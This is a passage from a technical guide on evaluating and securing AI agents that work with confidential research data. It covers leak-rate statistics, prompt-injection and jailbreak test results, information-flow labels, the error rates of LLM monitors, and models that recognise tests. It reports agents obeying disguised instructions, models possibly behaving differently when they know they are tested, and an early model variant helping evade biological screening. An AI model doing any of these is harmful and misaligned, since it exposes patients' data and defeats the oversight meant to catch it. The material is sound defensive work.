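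The sessions also have to be independent. Suppose the testers wrote 30 tasks and ran each one ten times. If the agent nearly always behaves the same way on a given task, the 300 sessions provide little more evidence than 30 would, and the bound is closer to 10%.

Output checking stops some leaks before release. If checkers caught 95% of them, an agent that leaked in 1% of sessions would cause about five disclosures in 10,000 sessions instead of 100. The real number would probably be higher, because checkers are likely to miss the same leaks that a careful agent misses, such as a saturated regression.

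### Hostile and unusual requests

The 3/n bound applies only if the tests and future sessions can be treated as random draws from the same pool. A hostile user breaks this assumption by choosing requests that work. Suppose one request in 10,000 makes the agent print a patient's row. A test of 300 random requests would have a 97% chance of missing all such requests, but a user who found one could use it in every session.

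Results for one kind of attack are also poor evidence about another. GPT-5.4-mini obeyed in all 18 trials when Baig and colleagues disguised a request as an order from the system, but in none of 18 when they hid the instruction in a guest's record. Three newer GPT-5.6 models resisted both attacks in all 30 trials, which is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 11%.

When users are hostile, the better measure is whether an agent withstands a whole series of attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes such a test for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's refusals. The attacker adjusts each attempt to the model's previous answers, and the model passes only if it resists every attempt. On a separate test of instructions planted in outside content, the model succeeded on 99.79% of queries. At that rate, an attacker making 330 independent attempts would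 have an even chance of succeeding at least once.

Honest requests can also be unlike the ones tested. Tests on health and earnings files reveal little about how an agent will handle a business survey in which one firm dominates each total. Testers should therefore report results separately for each type of data and task. If 300 clean sessions are split equally across ten types, each type has only 30 sessions, and the upper bound on its failure rate is 10%.

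### The missing benchmark

A data holder can't yet rely on a published benchmark. In their June 2026 survey, Lahjouji and Colaco compared 13 families of privacy tests. None tested an agent under a single privacy policy across databases, document collections, tools, memory and messages to other agents. An agent could pass separate tests of its database queries and its memory, yet read a value from a database, save it to memory and later send it to another agent. They also found no agreement on what evidence would prove that an agent had complied.

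Lahjouji and Colaco then compared nine kinds of protection. They concluded that only information-flow control covers both leakage through combined results and inference across sessions, though they rate it as an emerging method. In microdata research, it needs other protections alongside it to cover leakage through combined results.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and carries them over to everything derived from it. A confidentiality label limits who may receive a value, and an integrity label records whether its source is trustworthy. Software outside the model checks both labels before an action runs. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a design in which labels pass from the data a tool reads to the tool's result, and from the messages the model reads to its next action.

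Here is how labels could work for the invented file, with a local model.

| Event | Labels | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher asks a question | Public, trusted | No restriction |
| The agent's code computes the all-ages mean | Project only, trusted | The model may read it, but it can't leave |
| The model reads the mean and writes a summary | Project only, trusted | The summary can't leave, even if it omits the figure |
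| The model reads a clinical note | Project only, untrusted | Its next output can't trigger a sensitive action, such as changing permissions |
| The agent saves what it learned to memory | Project only, untrusted | Other projects can't load it |
| A checker approves the mean | Public, trusted, for that copy only | The copy may leave |

The summary has to keep the label because nobody can tell which of its words depend on the confidential mean. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that when several labelled values enter a language model, the only safe assumption is that all their labels apply to the output.

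The label on the saved memory prevents leakage between sessions, but labels alone would not stop differencing. Both means are labelled "project only", and both become public if a checker approves them, so the disclosure calculator has to compare them before approval. Labels could help by recording which patients each figure covers. Information-flow control can therefore ensure that every result is checked, but not that the check is correct.

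If the starting labels are right and the software covers every route by which data can leave, the restrictions hold whatever the model writes, even when a user is hostile. The guarantee of a differentially private interface also doesn't depend on how the agent behaves.

### Where labels block too much

Once the model has read a confidential mean, everything it writes is labelled confidential, including a description of a standard statistical method or a harmless question about an error message. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) warns that the label on an agent's context can quickly become too restrictive. One remedy is to hide confidential values from the planning model, which can refer to a result by name while other software handles the number.

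*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) takes this furthest. For each request, the model writes a complete plan before any tool runs. Software tracks the labels through the plan and rejects it if data would reach a forbidden destination or an untrusted value would control a sensitive action. The model never receives the results and can't revise a rejected plan. SPA stores the results with their labels and gives the model only a description of each one for later requests.

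SPA was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark that attacks agents through the content their tools return, and on a custom version of it with several linked requests.

| | AgentDojo | Linked requests |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded, with labels | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, without labels | 53.0% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, with labels | 29.0% | 35.3% |

The labels prevent the agent from completing nearly half the tasks it could otherwise complete, mainly because many legitimate tasks require it to act on information from outside sources. The loss might be smaller in a secure environment, though nobody has measured it, because the data holder prepares most of the columns and could label them as trusted, leaving only free text and imported files untrusted.

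An agent that never sees a result also can't notice that a mean looks too high and investigate. The model can include branches in an SPA plan, for example to merge any age group with fewer than 10 patients, but it can't plan for a problem that nobody foresaw.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests labels that measure how much confidential information an output carries. A mean over 12,000 patients could then have a weaker restriction than a single patient's row. But small amounts of information add up over many releases, so the labels would need a running total, much like a privacy budget.

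### Monitors and encrypted auditing

A monitor checks each action an agent proposes before it runs. Many monitors are themselves language models. They can assess things that labels don't record, such as whether a series of filters seems intended to identify one person, but they sometimes block acceptable actions or allow harmful ones.

*When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared monitors on 416 tool calls from published agent tests. A monitor's F1 score combines the share of unsafe calls it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

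| Monitor | F1 |
|---|---|
| StepGuard-4B, a language model | 0.882 |
| SealCall, which works on encrypted data | 0.837 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a smaller language model | 0.411 |

SealCall, the team's own system, lets an outside company help judge an agent's actions without reading them. Software under the user's control converts the task, the proposed call and relevant history into a list of numbers and encrypts it. The company calculates how closely the encrypted list resembles known unsafe examples. The user's software then decrypts the scores and blocks the call if the highest exceeds a threshold.

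Encryption changed none of the decisions in 760 comparisons. Scoring a call took 0.176 seconds on average, or about 0.66 seconds including preparation but not network delays.

The errors came from the method of judging. In a larger test with 1,252 calls, SealCall had an F1 of 0.840 and wrongly blocked 11.2% of safe calls. At a stricter setting, meant to keep wrongful blocks to 10%, it blocked 15.3% of safe calls and caught 82.3% of unsafe ones. A simple logistic regression on the same inputs did better, blocking 11.0% of safe calls and catching 93.6% of unsafe ones. In a session with 200 calls, one of them unsafe, SealCall at the stricter setting would block about 30 safe calls and have an 18% chance of missing the unsafe one.

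SealCall did worst when only the authorisation changed. Luo and colleagues wrote 80 scenarios in which the same call was safe or unsafe depending on, for example, its purpose or approved recipient. Each scenario had four cases, and SealCall did not get all four right in any scenario. This is a serious weakness for a secure environment, where approvals differ between projects. Software that checks a list of permissions should therefore decide whether a call is authorised.

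Audit logs need this kind of protection because they are as confidential as the records, and sending them to an outside auditor could disclose microdata. A data holder that runs its own monitor inside the environment doesn't need encryption. SealCall is more useful when the data holder relies on outside expertise, although it must trust the outside company to calculate the scores honestly.

Reviewers' reports on real logs also need output checking. If a reviewer wrote that session 41 revealed the income of the only man over 80 and included the figure, the report would itself disclose his income.

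### Agents that recognise a test

Test results are useful only if the agent behaves the same way in real work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes this finding and concludes that, unless OpenAI changes its approach, people should assume future Astra models always recognise when they are being tested.

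Recognising a test can distort an agent's results in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it realises its actions have no real consequences. For example, an agent might be careless with the 12 patients because it realises they are invented.

However, recognising a test does not always change behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as usual. In another, only five of 25 models had a compliance gap of more than 1% between the two settings. These results are somewhat reassuring, but a 1% gap would matter to a data holder trying to establish that the leak rate is below 0.1%.

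Testers can't assume a model is unaware that it is being tested just because it never says so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it studied distinguished test prompts from real ones to some degree. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also warns that a model's silence is not evidence that it is unaware. The report compares how often the model mentions being tested during evaluations with how often it does so in real use, which can at least expose unrealistic tests.

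Agents are less likely to recognise a test when it is realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that models showed far more signs of knowing they were being tested in traditional evaluations than in real use, while rates in simulated deployments were within 2.6 times the real ones. A data holder could similarly rerun researchers' past requests on invented files with the same column names, missing-value codes and errors as the real data, since an agent would easily recognise a file of 12 patients with round incomes as a test.

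Some requests will still look like tests. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, says this may be unavoidable for high-stakes tasks that models rarely meet in real use. A data holder should also compare tests with replays of real sessions. If the agent opened unnecessary columns in 3% of real sessions but only 0.1% of tests, the test results would be a poor guide to how it behaves in real use.

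### Which version the evidence covers

Each method supports a different claim, and some of those claims expire when the agent changes.

| Method | What a clean result supports | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Test suite | With 95% confidence, a leak rate below about 3/n in similar sessions | The exact combination of model, instructions and tools tested |
| Marker records | No recognisable copy of a marker in the places searched | The sessions searched |
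| Log replay | No disclosure that the calculator can detect | One session and the earlier releases included |
| Information-flow control | No labelled data leaves by an unapproved route | Any model, while the labels and surrounding software remain correct |
| Monitor | No action that the monitor judged unsafe | The actions it examined, subject to its error rates |

A model's name alone doesn't identify what passed a test. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of whether the model would help someone evade biological screening. With OpenAI's external filters off, an early variant rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. All the variants SecureBio assessed used the same underlying model checkpoint with different safeguards.

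The tested version of an agent includes the model's weights, the agent's standing instructions and tools, the software that summarises long sessions, and the local disclosure rules. New summarising software could remove a rule that the old software kept, even if the model is unchanged. Staff should record all these parts with each test result and repeat all the tests when any part changes.

Staff can more easily confirm that a local model is the one they tested, because they can check that its files are identical. The provider of a hosted model could change it without telling the data holder, so the contract should require a fixed version and notice before any change.
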